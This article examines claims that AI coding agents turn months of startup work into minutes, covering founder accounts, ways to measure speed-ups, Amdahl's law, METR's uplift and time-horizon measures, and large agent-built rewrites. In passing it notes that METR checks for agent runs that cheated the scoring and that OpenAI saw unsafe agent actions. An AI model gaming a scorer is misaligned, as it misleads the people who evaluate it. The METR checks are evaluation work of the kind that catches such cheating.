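# Can AI coding agents turn months of startup work into minutes? The claims, the evidence and how to measure the speed-up

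## What is claimed when people say AI turns months of startup work into minutes?

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language, then edits files, runs programs and tests, and corrects its own work. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses each step. Companies have sold such agents widely since 2025, and founders and engineers have published many accounts of agents finishing in minutes, hours or days what had taken a team months. The results they describe range from rough demonstrations to businesses with paying customers. Many of these founders and engineers sell AI tools, AI training or a product of their own.

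The best-known account comes from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the Gemini API, which gives outside programmers access to Google's AI models. On January 3, 2026, Dogan wrote on X that Google had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", systems that coordinate many AI agents. Dogan had given a description of the problem to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour." The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026). Dogan had no obvious reason to flatter the product, since Anthropic competes with Google. In replies collected in The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), Dogan also explained that Google allows Claude Code only for open-source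 projects.

The prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no confidential details. In a follow-up that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on a weblog, Dogan described the result as "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas". A day later, Dogan explained that Google had built several versions of the system over the year, each with trade-offs, and that none had clearly won. Dogan wrote that a coding agent given the best surviving ideas can produce a decent toy version in about an hour. The result "isn't production grade", but it was a useful starting point.

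The hour produced a simplified version of one design, while the year had gone largely on choosing between designs, so the two are a poor comparison. How much of the design came from Dogan is less clear. According to the clarification, the prompt contained the surviving ideas, but PPC Land quotes a reply in which Dogan, who by then knew the ideal pattern, wrote that Claude Code "was able to come up with it without instructions". Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, took the story as a sign that AI "cuts through bureaucracy". Gene Sobolev, another engineer, had used coding agents to rebuild a three-year project within hours, and credited the speed entirely to having spent those three years on it. By contrast, a new idea had taken Sobolev a few months to understand.

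### Three generations of tools

Dogan also said that the tools could complete single lines of code in 2022 and whole sections in 2023. In 2024 they could work across several files and build simple apps. By 2025 they could create and restructure entire codebases, which Dogan had thought in 2023 was five years away.

The earliest commercial tools were coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft, worked as an autocomplete, predicting the next piece of code as the programmer typed. Cursor, a code editor, added a chat where the programmer could ask questions.

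Agents that work beside a person came next, and Claude Code is the standard example. Noah Brier, who co-founded a technology consultancy, explained how it works on a Bloomberg podcast that PPC Land (2026) reported on. Anthropic let the model read and write files on the user's computer and run the computer's basic commands. The files act as a memory, because the model itself retains nothing between conversations. The commands let it run the program it has just written and check whether it works. On each job, Brier settles a plan with the agent before letting it write code.

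A person can also hand an agent a whole task and come back to a result. Brier uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this way for simple, tightly defined jobs, and works with Claude Code on complicated ones. With five sessions running at once, Brier had personally written only a few hundred lines of code in three months.

The difference lies partly in how people use a product. Claude Code can run many tasks in parallel. Anthropic's *The Claude Code guide for startups* describes an engineer at the health-technology company Commure who assigned a separate Claude agent to each of about 13 tasks. The date of a claim also matters, because a founder's story from early 2025 is about much weaker tools than one from late 2026.

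### From an idea to a paying customer

Dogan's distinction between a toy and a production-grade system makes sense only in light of all the work of building a product. A startup has to find a need that people will pay to have met, design a product that meets it, write the code, review it for mistakes and test that the program behaves as it should. After release, the team has to fix faults, close security holes and keep backups. It also has to sell the product. Teams rarely go through these stages just once and in order. They may return to the design after a customer complains, or to the code after a test fails.

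During coding, review and testing, a change follows a fairly fixed path. The programmer or agent saves work as a commit, which is one labelled change to the program's code. A pull request submits one or more commits for others to review. Colleagues read it and ask for corrections, while automated tests check that nothing has broken. Once somebody approves the pull request, its changes join the main program. From time to time the team packages the main program as a release, the version that users receive. Commit counts therefore measure activity near the start of this path, and release counts measure output at the end.

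Anthropic's guide is marketing for Claude Code, but it describes fairly openly how much of this path remains when agents write the code. None of the startups in it lets agents add code to the main program unchecked. Clay, which makes sales software, holds quarterly reviews to decide which prototypes (versions that show an idea working but aren't reliable enough for paying users) enter its product plans. Victor Hunt, who runs the startup Zingage, recalled that when he gave Claude full autonomy early on, it quickly produced plausible code that drifted away from the design of the company's system. The team then wrote 567 lines of rules about how the system works.

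### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that **somebody made a prototype quickly**. Dogan's account is one example. Another comes from Chloe Samaha, who had no training in software and whose San Francisco startup, BOND, sells an "AI chief of staff" for executives. Samaha told GBH, in *Anyone can use AI chatbots to vibe code* (2025), that a partner had built the back end, the part users don't see, in six hours, and that the front end took Samaha about an hour and a half. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code.) BOND later put a product on the market, but those hours cover only the first working version.

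A second group of people report that **an agent copied an existing system**. In 2015 three developers spent three months building Afrostream, a streaming service for African and African-American films and shows. One of its co-founders has since rebuilt it in five hours, according to AI Productivity's *Developer Rebuilds 10-Year-Old Startup Codebase with Claude Code in 5 Hours*. This is one of the few accounts that compare the agent's time with the known duration of a real project. But the co-founder gave Claude Code the old code, so the design was already settled.

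Monday.com, which sells project-management software, is a popular target for copies. The claim in the title of CTech's *We built monday in four hours using our system* (2026) comes from people with their own system to promote. Reporters at the television network CNBC, who had no such system and no coding experience, reproduced the core features in under an hour for $5 to $15, according to The Biggish's *CNBC reporters clone Monday.com in under an hour using Claude Code*. Their dashboard could assign work, track its status and connect to calendars and email. The copy shows how cheap the visible part of a product has become to build, but it leaves out the work a software company does to keep its product running for thousands of customers.

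A more ambitious claim is that **a product reached customers**. *Chief AI Officer at GenAIPI on building a million-dollar business with Replit* is Asplund's interview with Jon Cheney for Sacra, a firm that sells research on companies. Cheney, who cannot write code, founded GenAIPI, which sells AI courses and certificates. He built its whole platform with Replit, an online service that turns written instructions into working software and hosts it. He launched after three days and about 35 hours of work, at a cost of around $140. The first customer came a couple of days later, and revenue approached $200,000 within a couple of months. Cheney estimates that a traditional team in 2020 would have needed 12 to 18 months and $2–3 million, which would make his launch roughly 120 to 180 times faster in calendar time.

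The customers and the revenue make this account interesting. The comparison is much shakier, because Cheney worked it out alone and after the fact, and his company sells training in Replit. Replit's own case study puts the saving at $3.2 million, but it also includes a software contractor's quote of $105,000 for the platform, about a thirtieth of that sum. Cheney also had relevant experience. He had led a technology company for a decade, and he spent a couple of hundred hours on Replit projects before comparing it with its rivals.

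Kostiantyn Vlasenko, a project manager in Kyiv, had never written code before February 2026, when he began Respiro, an iPhone app that detects stress and offers breathing exercises. Anthropic, which sells the tool he used, told his story in *How a non-technical project manager built and shipped a stress management app* (2026). The article gives three durations: 72 hours, which probably refers to the version he made for an Anthropic programming contest; "a month later" for the app's arrival in the App Store; and just under six weeks from idea to a full-featured version ready for the store. Claude also walked him through Apple's approval process, set up user analytics and suggested asking psychologists to recommend the app. Respiro had hundreds of users by May, and Anthropic mentions no revenue. Nobody in the article estimates how long the work would have taken without AI, and Vlasenko, who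 could not program, might never have built the app. He thinks building is "the easy part" and finds it much harder to explain to people why they should care.

Large companies now make similar claims. Brian Yang of OpenAI told a conference of software engineers that Codex agents had built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. The headline of InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes it as a $100 million product built in six weeks. Yang also described layers of testing, reviews of pull requests in batches, and failures that included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

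Other founders report taking much longer with similar tools. James Stryker, a hardware engineer formerly at Apple, needed five months of 100-hour weeks, upwards of 2,000 hours, to launch DrawSolve, which does engineering calculations from hand sketches. Stryker (2026) writes in *5 Months Building With AI* that agents rarely went wrong on the website, login and payments but constantly did in the new core logic. Every day Stryker had to stop one from adding complexity instead of fixing the root cause of a bug. The difference between routine and new work may explain some of the gap between Stryker's hours and Cheney's 35, since Cheney's site, with its courses, tests and payments, looks closer to the work that agents handle well. Isabella Young, who had never programmed, spent months building a parenting app with Claude, ran into problems the AI could not solve, and then gave the rebuild to a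 professional studio, according to Dynamic Business' *From solo AI build to App Store launch*.

The remaining claim is that **a company needs fewer people**. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, said that ten engineers could do what might otherwise have taken 50 or 100 (Fortune, *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work*, 2025). That is 5x to 10x the output per engineer, though Tan is an investor in the startups concerned. Anthropic's guide for startups likewise describes its interviewees as shipping "like organizations ten times their size". The figures directly below that phrase are much smaller, at 2–3x engineering productivity and 30% more features shipped (1.3x).

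Sometimes the AI itself estimates how long a larger team would have taken. In *I need a key and the lock is inside out*, Flowers describes shipping in six days what "Claude estimates" would take a ten-person startup six months, a speed-up of about 30x. Claude also did the building.

### Why the share of code is not a speed

Alongside claims about speed, companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic, for example, put its share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026). Some startups say AI writes 95% of their code. These figures are proportions of lines of code, so they don't measure how much time AI saved.

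Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them typing code. If an agent does 95% of the typing and uses none of the engineer's time, the same work takes 30.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.3x. If the engineer spends the 9.5 saved hours writing instructions and correcting the results, the speed-up is 1x. AI writes 95% of the code in both cases, and the same share could go with a very large speed-up for an engineer who used to do little except type.

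In *Engineering at AI Speed*, Adam Wolff, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, describes a team that ships 90% of its production code (the code that real users depend on) with its own agents. He argues that deciding how the system should work, and learning quickly whether that decision was right, is harder than writing the code, which is not the bottleneck (the stage that limits total output).

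OpenAI's engineers have made both sorts of claim about one project. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team spent five months building an internal product with no hand-written code. The team separately estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. AI also wrote all the code for the ChatGPT advertising product that took six weeks. For either project, a claim about speed requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand, and for the internal product Lopopolo's team made that estimate itself.

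## What counts as a speed-up?

A speed-up is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a job takes ten hours by hand and five with a coding agent, the speed-up is 2x. A figure below 1x means AI slowed the work down. The time with AI is fairly easy to record, but somebody has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, as Lopopolo's team did. People who agree on every estimate can still report very different speed-ups if they count different hours or different work.

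### Percentages and multipliers

Researchers often report a speed-up as a percentage instead of a multiplier, and the conversion is easy to get wrong. In a randomised trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a small web server in 55.8% less time than those without it. They needed 44.2% of the time, which is a speed-up of about 2.3x (1/0.442). *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the same result as a 55.8% increase in productivity. Productivity means output per hour, so that would be a speed-up of only 1.56x.

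A minus sign can also make a speed-up look like a slowdown. METR (2026), a nonprofit research institute that measures what AI systems can do and how much they speed people up, found in a trial in early 2025 that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84x (a slowdown). The same article gives a later estimate as "a speedup of -18%". This means tasks took 18% less time, so the speed-up is 1/0.82, or 1.22x.

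Percentages also make very large speed-ups look more alike than they are. A 90% cut in time is a 10x speed-up, a 98% cut is 50x and a 99% cut is 100x. If someone remembers a three-month project and thinks AI cut the time by "98 or 99%", their estimate of the speed-up is uncertain by a factor of two.

### Active time, calendar time and machine time

There are at least three ways to measure how long a job takes with a coding agent. Active human time is the hours a person spends on it. Calendar time is the time from start to finish, including waiting. Machine time is how long the agents run.

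Suppose a job would take an engineer 12 hours by hand. With an agent, the engineer spends half an hour writing instructions, the agent works for three hours, and the engineer spends another half hour checking the result. Now suppose the engineer does four such jobs in one day, writing the instructions one after another and checking each result as it comes in.

| | One job | Four jobs, overlapping |
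|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Active human time | 1 hour (12x) | 4 hours (12x) |
| Start to finish | 4 hours (3x) | 5.5 hours (8.7x) |
| Machine time | 3 hours (4x) | 12 hours (4x) |

All of these speed-ups are correct. Running agents side by side nearly triples the speed-up from start to finish but doesn't change the speed-up in active time. Which one matters depends on who is asking. A founder racing to launch cares about the time from start to finish, and an employer cares about the hours it pays for. Machine time mostly affects the cost of running the agents.

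The time without AI is ambiguous in the same way when a team did the work. Afrostream, for example, took three developers three months, and the rebuild took five hours. If three months is 12 weeks of 40 hours, the original took 480 working hours on the calendar and 1,440 hours of labour. The speed-up is therefore 96x in calendar working hours and 288x in labour, if the two products are equivalent.

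People also compare times measured in different ways without noticing. Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *The Work Life of Developers*, logged the computers of 20 professional developers and found that the working day spanned 8.4 hours on average, of which the developers spent 4.3 using the mouse or keyboard. The rest included meetings and other work, so 4.3 hours understates their labour. Still, someone who counts the old project in whole working days and the new one in hours at the keyboard gets an apparent speed-up of almost 2x from the mismatch alone.

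Measuring active time gets harder once several agents run at once. Some developers in METR's later trial said they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and so struggled to say how long a task had taken. For an analysis of its own staff's Claude Code sessions, METR (2026) divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window once if the person had typed at least one message in it, however many agents they were talking to. The method is sensible but rough, since it leaves out twenty minutes of silent reading and counts a message that takes ten seconds to type as ten minutes.

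Machine time is the easiest measure to log, but also the one most easily mistaken for a speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. That doesn't make the researchers 3.1 or 4.1 times faster, because an agent may need more or less time than a person for the same task, and some of its work fails or goes unused.

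### Amdahl's law

Coding is one stage of building a product, so a coding agent that speeds it up does not speed up the whole project by the same factor. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers with many processors, which can split only part of a program among them.

Let the whole job take 1 unit of time without AI. Call the share of that time that AI accelerates *s*, and the speed-up on that share *k*. The part that AI leaves alone still takes 1 − *s*. The accelerated part used to take *s* and now takes *s*/*k*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

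S = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *s*). If coding is 30% of a project, a 2x agent gives 1.18x overall and a 10x agent gives 1.37x. An agent that wrote all the code instantly would give 1.43x. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, calculates that a 20x gain on 20% of the work would speed up the whole by 1.235x, close to the ceiling of 1.25x.

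So a lot depends on the true size of *s*. The study by Meyer and colleagues is probably the best source, because it relies mainly on logs instead of memory and predates AI coding tools. Their software recorded the active program every ten seconds for about 11 working days per person at four companies, and prompted the developers roughly once an hour to report what they had been doing. Coding, which included reading and navigating code as well as editing it, took 21.0% of their time. Email took 14.5% and work-related browsing 11.4%. The share for coding could be somewhat higher, because remote-desktop sessions that the researchers couldn't classify took another 12%.

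Other studies put coding at anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of developers' time, mostly because they define coding differently. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending about 11% of their week coding. The survey listed debugging (9%), code review (5%), refactoring and test-writing separately. Only 8% of invited developers responded, and a company-wide push on security at the time may have distorted how they spent their week. *Academia x Industry* (2026) cites a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers, in which coding, bug fixing, testing, documentation and code review together took around 44% of their time. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports a figure above 60% for coding, including debugging and refactoring.

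| What counts as coding | Share of time | Overall speed-up if AI makes it 10x faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding alone (Kumar and colleagues) | 11% | 1.11x | 1.12x |
| Reading, editing and navigating code (Meyer and colleagues) | 21% | 1.23x | 1.27x |
| Coding, bug fixing, testing, documentation and review (*Academia x Industry*) | 44% | 1.66x | 1.79x |
| Coding with debugging, refactoring and similar work (*Knowledge Activation*) | 60% | 2.17x | 2.5x |

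The broader definitions suit today's agents better, since an agent also runs tests and fixes the bugs it finds.

The formula needs the share of time that coding took before AI, which recent figures may not give. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that 21 developers spent 29% of a regular week writing code, but they already used AI for it. If AI had doubled their coding speed, coding's share without it would have been about 45%.

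None of these studies covers a solo founder building a first product, who has few meetings and no old system to maintain. For such a founder, *s* might be 0.9, which raises the ceiling to 10x. Working alone also avoids the hiring, meetings and handovers that a team would have needed, so AI can remove work that no time-use study would count as coding. This is probably the best case for very large multipliers. Even then, a 100x gain on a whole project requires AI to accelerate at least 99% of the hours in it. Jon Cheney's estimate for GenAIPI, 12 to 18 months cut to three days, would require an even higher share.

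The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before, but *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real work doesn't run like that. If a team reviews code every Thursday, finishing on Tuesday instead of Wednesday saves no calendar time. The formula also assumes that *k* holds for everything in *s*. People give an agent the requests they expect it to do well, so a 5x gain on those requests is weak evidence of the gain on the rest of their coding.

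### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories disputed this in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), arguing that in practice people keep the running time fixed and let the problem grow. He described three programs of which between 0.4% and 0.8% could not be split between processors. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula allows them a speed-up of roughly 110x to 200x. Gustafson's team measured 1,016x to 1,021x, because they gave the larger machine a larger problem and compared its running time with the time a single processor would have needed for that same problem.

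The same thing happens in an engineer's day. METR's analysis of its own staff's sessions gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours, at 4x, and sits in meetings for the other four, at 1x. Without AI, that day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the speed-up is 20/8, or 2.5x. If the researcher instead spent four hours coding and four in meetings *before* AI, the same work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, and the speed-up would be 8/5, or 1.6x, even though coding is 4x faster in both cases.

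In May 2026, METR distinguished three kinds of "uplift", its term for the gain from AI. **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. **Uplift on new tasks** is how much longer their current work would take without AI. **Uplift in value** compares the worth of what they produce now with that of what they produced before.

For each type of task, let *a* be the hours that one such task takes without AI and *b* the hours it takes with AI. Let *x* be the number of these tasks that people did before AI and *y* the number they do now. Let *u* be the value of a whole set of tasks. Adding up over all types of task:

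- uplift on old tasks = Σ*ax* / Σ*bx*
- uplift on new tasks = Σ*ay* / Σ*by*
- uplift in value = *u*(*y*) / *u*(*x*)

METR's central claim is that the uplift in value is always at least as large as the uplift on old tasks and no larger than the uplift on new tasks. The proof assumes little more than that people choose the best use of their time.

The uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on the gain in value. If those tasks now go 1.5x faster, a person could do 1.5 times as much of everything they did before in the same working day, which would be worth 1.5 times as much. They may do better by shifting towards the work that AI speeds up most, and they won't choose to do worse.

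The uplift on new tasks, those a person does now that they have AI, is an upper limit on the gain in value. A person might now do in one day work that would have taken three days without AI. Before AI, they could have done a third of that work in a day, and it would have been worth a third as much. They chose to do something else, so what they did was worth at least that third. The gain in value is therefore at most 3x.

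Economists have used the same reasoning about the cost of living since the 1920s, with prices in place of hours. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state the conditions exactly in *Formal Uplift*. The person has the same amount of time before and after, and divides it to maximise value. The value function is "homogeneous of degree one", meaning that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

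That last condition is doubtful for a startup, whose customers won't pay double for double the features. If extra output brings diminishing returns, the gain in value can be even smaller than the uplift on old tasks. Where value has no natural unit, Cunningham and Whitfill suggest asking how much more time a person without AI would need to produce the same value. METR adds that people allocate time according to how much they *think* AI helps, and may use it partly to learn or because they expect it to improve. It concedes that such factors could reverse the order in practice.

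In METR's worked example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks would now take 4 + 2 = 6 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33x. The new tasks would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5x. METR assumes value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is higher for a given total when the two are balanced. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x.

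In the more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer again splits the day evenly, and goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, and the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without it.

| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
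| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

The top row is Amdahl's law with *s* = 0.5, and the bottom row is Gustafson's version. The gap between them widens as the speed-up grows. If pull requests became 100x faster, the same formulas would give 1.98x on old tasks, 10x in value and 50.5x on new tasks. The meaning of a claim that months became minutes therefore depends heavily on which measure the speaker has in mind.

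The middle row depends on how well more of one thing makes up for less of another. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates the gain from a 5x speed-up on work that took 10% of a person's time before AI. If the person needs that work and the rest in fixed proportions, output rises to 1.09x its earlier level, the same as under Amdahl's law. With the kind of trade-off in METR's example, it rises to 1.18x, and with easier substitution to 1.4x. If the accelerated work can replace everything else, the person does nothing else and output rises to the full 5x. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compares the two extremes to left and right shoes, which are useless apart, and to butter and margarine.

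### Cadillac tasks

Economists call it substitution when people reorganise their work around what AI does quickly. Some of the new work was always valuable but used to take too long. People do the rest only because it now takes almost no time, and researchers at METR call these "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham compares the change to a Cadillac falling to the price of a Toyota without all cars becoming cheaper. A Toyota driver who now gets a Cadillac is better off, but by much less than the fall in the Cadillac's price.

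Kwa's examples from METR include completely redoing a project's statistical method for one sanity check and building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one from a single request. Such an app would previously have taken months and now takes minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill consider the gain in value modest because that author had done almost no personal software development before.

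For example, an engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend half an hour getting an agent to build an internal dashboard that would have taken 480 hours, or 12 weeks, by hand. The speed-up on that job is 480/0.5, or 960x. The engineer spends the other 39.5 hours that week on the usual work, at the usual speed.

The week's output would have taken 39.5 + 480 = 519.5 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 13x. The uplift on old tasks is 1x, because the dashboard wasn't among them. The gain in value depends on what the dashboard is worth in hours of the engineer's ordinary work. If it is worth two hours, the week is worth 41.5 ordinary hours instead of 40, a gain of 1.04x. If it is worth 20 hours, the gain is 1.49x.

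The 960x figure is very weak evidence about which of these is right. The engineer didn't build the dashboard when it would have taken 480 hours but did when it took half an hour, so it was presumably worth something between the two, and any value in that range fits the facts. Kwa uses the lower limit in the same way, arguing that most METR staff get less than 25x on barely useful code, so that code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much per unit of time as the ordinary code they would write by hand.

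People seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about each separately. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median answers were 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value.

A 960x speed-up can also apply to work that somebody would have done anyway. Suppose the 480 hours are the coding for a startup's first product, and getting that product to paying customers would take 1,600 hours in all. The agent saves almost all of the 480 hours but the other 1,120 remain, so the whole project goes 1.43x as fast. That is a real saving of about 30%, because the founders had already decided the product was worth 1,600 hours.

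The argument from past behaviour is weakest for people who had no choice. Kostiantyn Vlasenko couldn't write code, so the fact that he hadn't built an app before Respiro doesn't show how much he would have valued one. The same is true of a founder who couldn't afford to hire a team. METR's survey report lists this as a reason measures of speed can understate the gain, because they miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible. For these founders, it is hard even to define how long the work would have taken without AI, and a product's users and revenue are better evidence of what AI added than a count of hours.

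## How much software can agents build largely on their own?

If agents turn months of work into minutes, they should be able to finish, under test conditions, software that takes a skilled person weeks, and some can. METR has tracked the length of task that agents can handle since 2025, and several engineers have described agents rebuilding programs of half a million lines or more. Agents do much worse when nobody has decided in advance what a correct result looks like, as is often the case in a startup.

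### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour and that horizon was doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

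To get such a figure, METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

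p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 91% of the time on tasks of 2.7 hours. The horizon is measured in human time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

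The exact number is uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the time humans need was more often estimated for those than for shorter ones. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

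*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

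Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily, so this finding is no reason to expect the trend to slow. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach a 160-hour working month in about nine months.

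### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, and says someone familiar with the code would be faster. This difference matters less for a founder starting with no code than for an engineer working in an old codebase.

In November METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

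Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at perhaps three hours or a little less, about a tenth of METR's figure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at a stricter 80% success rate. Naam finds an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours to be 133 times too long against data from OpenAI and 177 times too long against data from Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a general index of benchmarks, not measured by METR, and it describes the strongest model of the time. In a like-for-like comparison, the gaps shrink to 33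 and 41 times. Naam also considers objections, including that some of the tasks were impossible. Even so, it is hard to explain a gap this large by the conversion alone.

The horizon can also understate what agents are able to build. METR does not count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so it treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the work on a software product can be split up too. A product that needs 480 hours of coding doesn't require an agent with a 480-hour horizon if someone can divide it into pieces of a few hours that fit together. METR's typical long task is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

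### Programs of several hundred thousand lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes porting about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025.

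That is almost 49,000 lines a day. If an engineer could port 1,000 lines a day by hand, which is generous, the job would take 535 working days, so the agents were about 49x faster. To review all the code at the rate the agents wrote it, an engineer working 16 hours a day would have had to read about 3,000 lines an hour, so confidence in the result has to come mostly from running the code.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That estimate implies a speed-up of 3.4x to 6.9x in calendar time. If the team had eight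 people, the speed-up in labour would be 27x to 55x, before counting the supporting team's hours.

Another rewrite, pgrust, is Michael Malis's attempt to rebuild the widely used database Postgres. Luu takes it seriously in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* because Malis's testing has uncovered bugs in Postgres, including one that could make valid operations fail and several memory-handling errors. Malis still has bugs to fix in pgrust too. Luu also warns that almost all such rewrites are worthless, so the few that people discuss seriously are poor evidence of the usual result.

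Agents coded OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT in six weeks. Of the large builds, it is the closest to startup work because it was a new product rather than a rewrite. The team ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the damage from mistakes). InfoQ reported that Brian Yang told the conference that engineers were becoming managers of agents. But six weeks is calendar time, and the speed-up in labour also depends on how many engineers were managing agents.

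James Stryker built DrawSolve much more slowly. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) reports that it has over 300,000 lines of code, with tests about three-quarters as long as the product. He ran more than a thousand agent sessions in those five months of 100-hour weeks.

| Build | Size | Time | People | Lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, ported to Rust | 535,000 lines | 11 days | One engineer supervising | 49,000 |
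| GitHub's Copilot agent, rebuilt in Rust | Over 800,000 lines | About 3.5 months | One engineer for most of it, backed by a team | 7,500 |
| DrawSolve, new product | Over 300,000 lines | 5 months | One founder | 2,000 |

Lines of code are a crude measure, and agents can write far more of them than a product needs. In DrawSolve's second week on the market, Stryker deleted about 100,000 lines and cut an 89-step process to 15 steps, because newly released models could do long stretches of it in one go. Still, the differences are large, with Bun's port producing about 24 times as many lines a day as DrawSolve. Much of the gap probably comes from DrawSolve's new core logic, where the agents needed constant correction. Stryker also had to build systems to stop them from writing near-duplicate functions.

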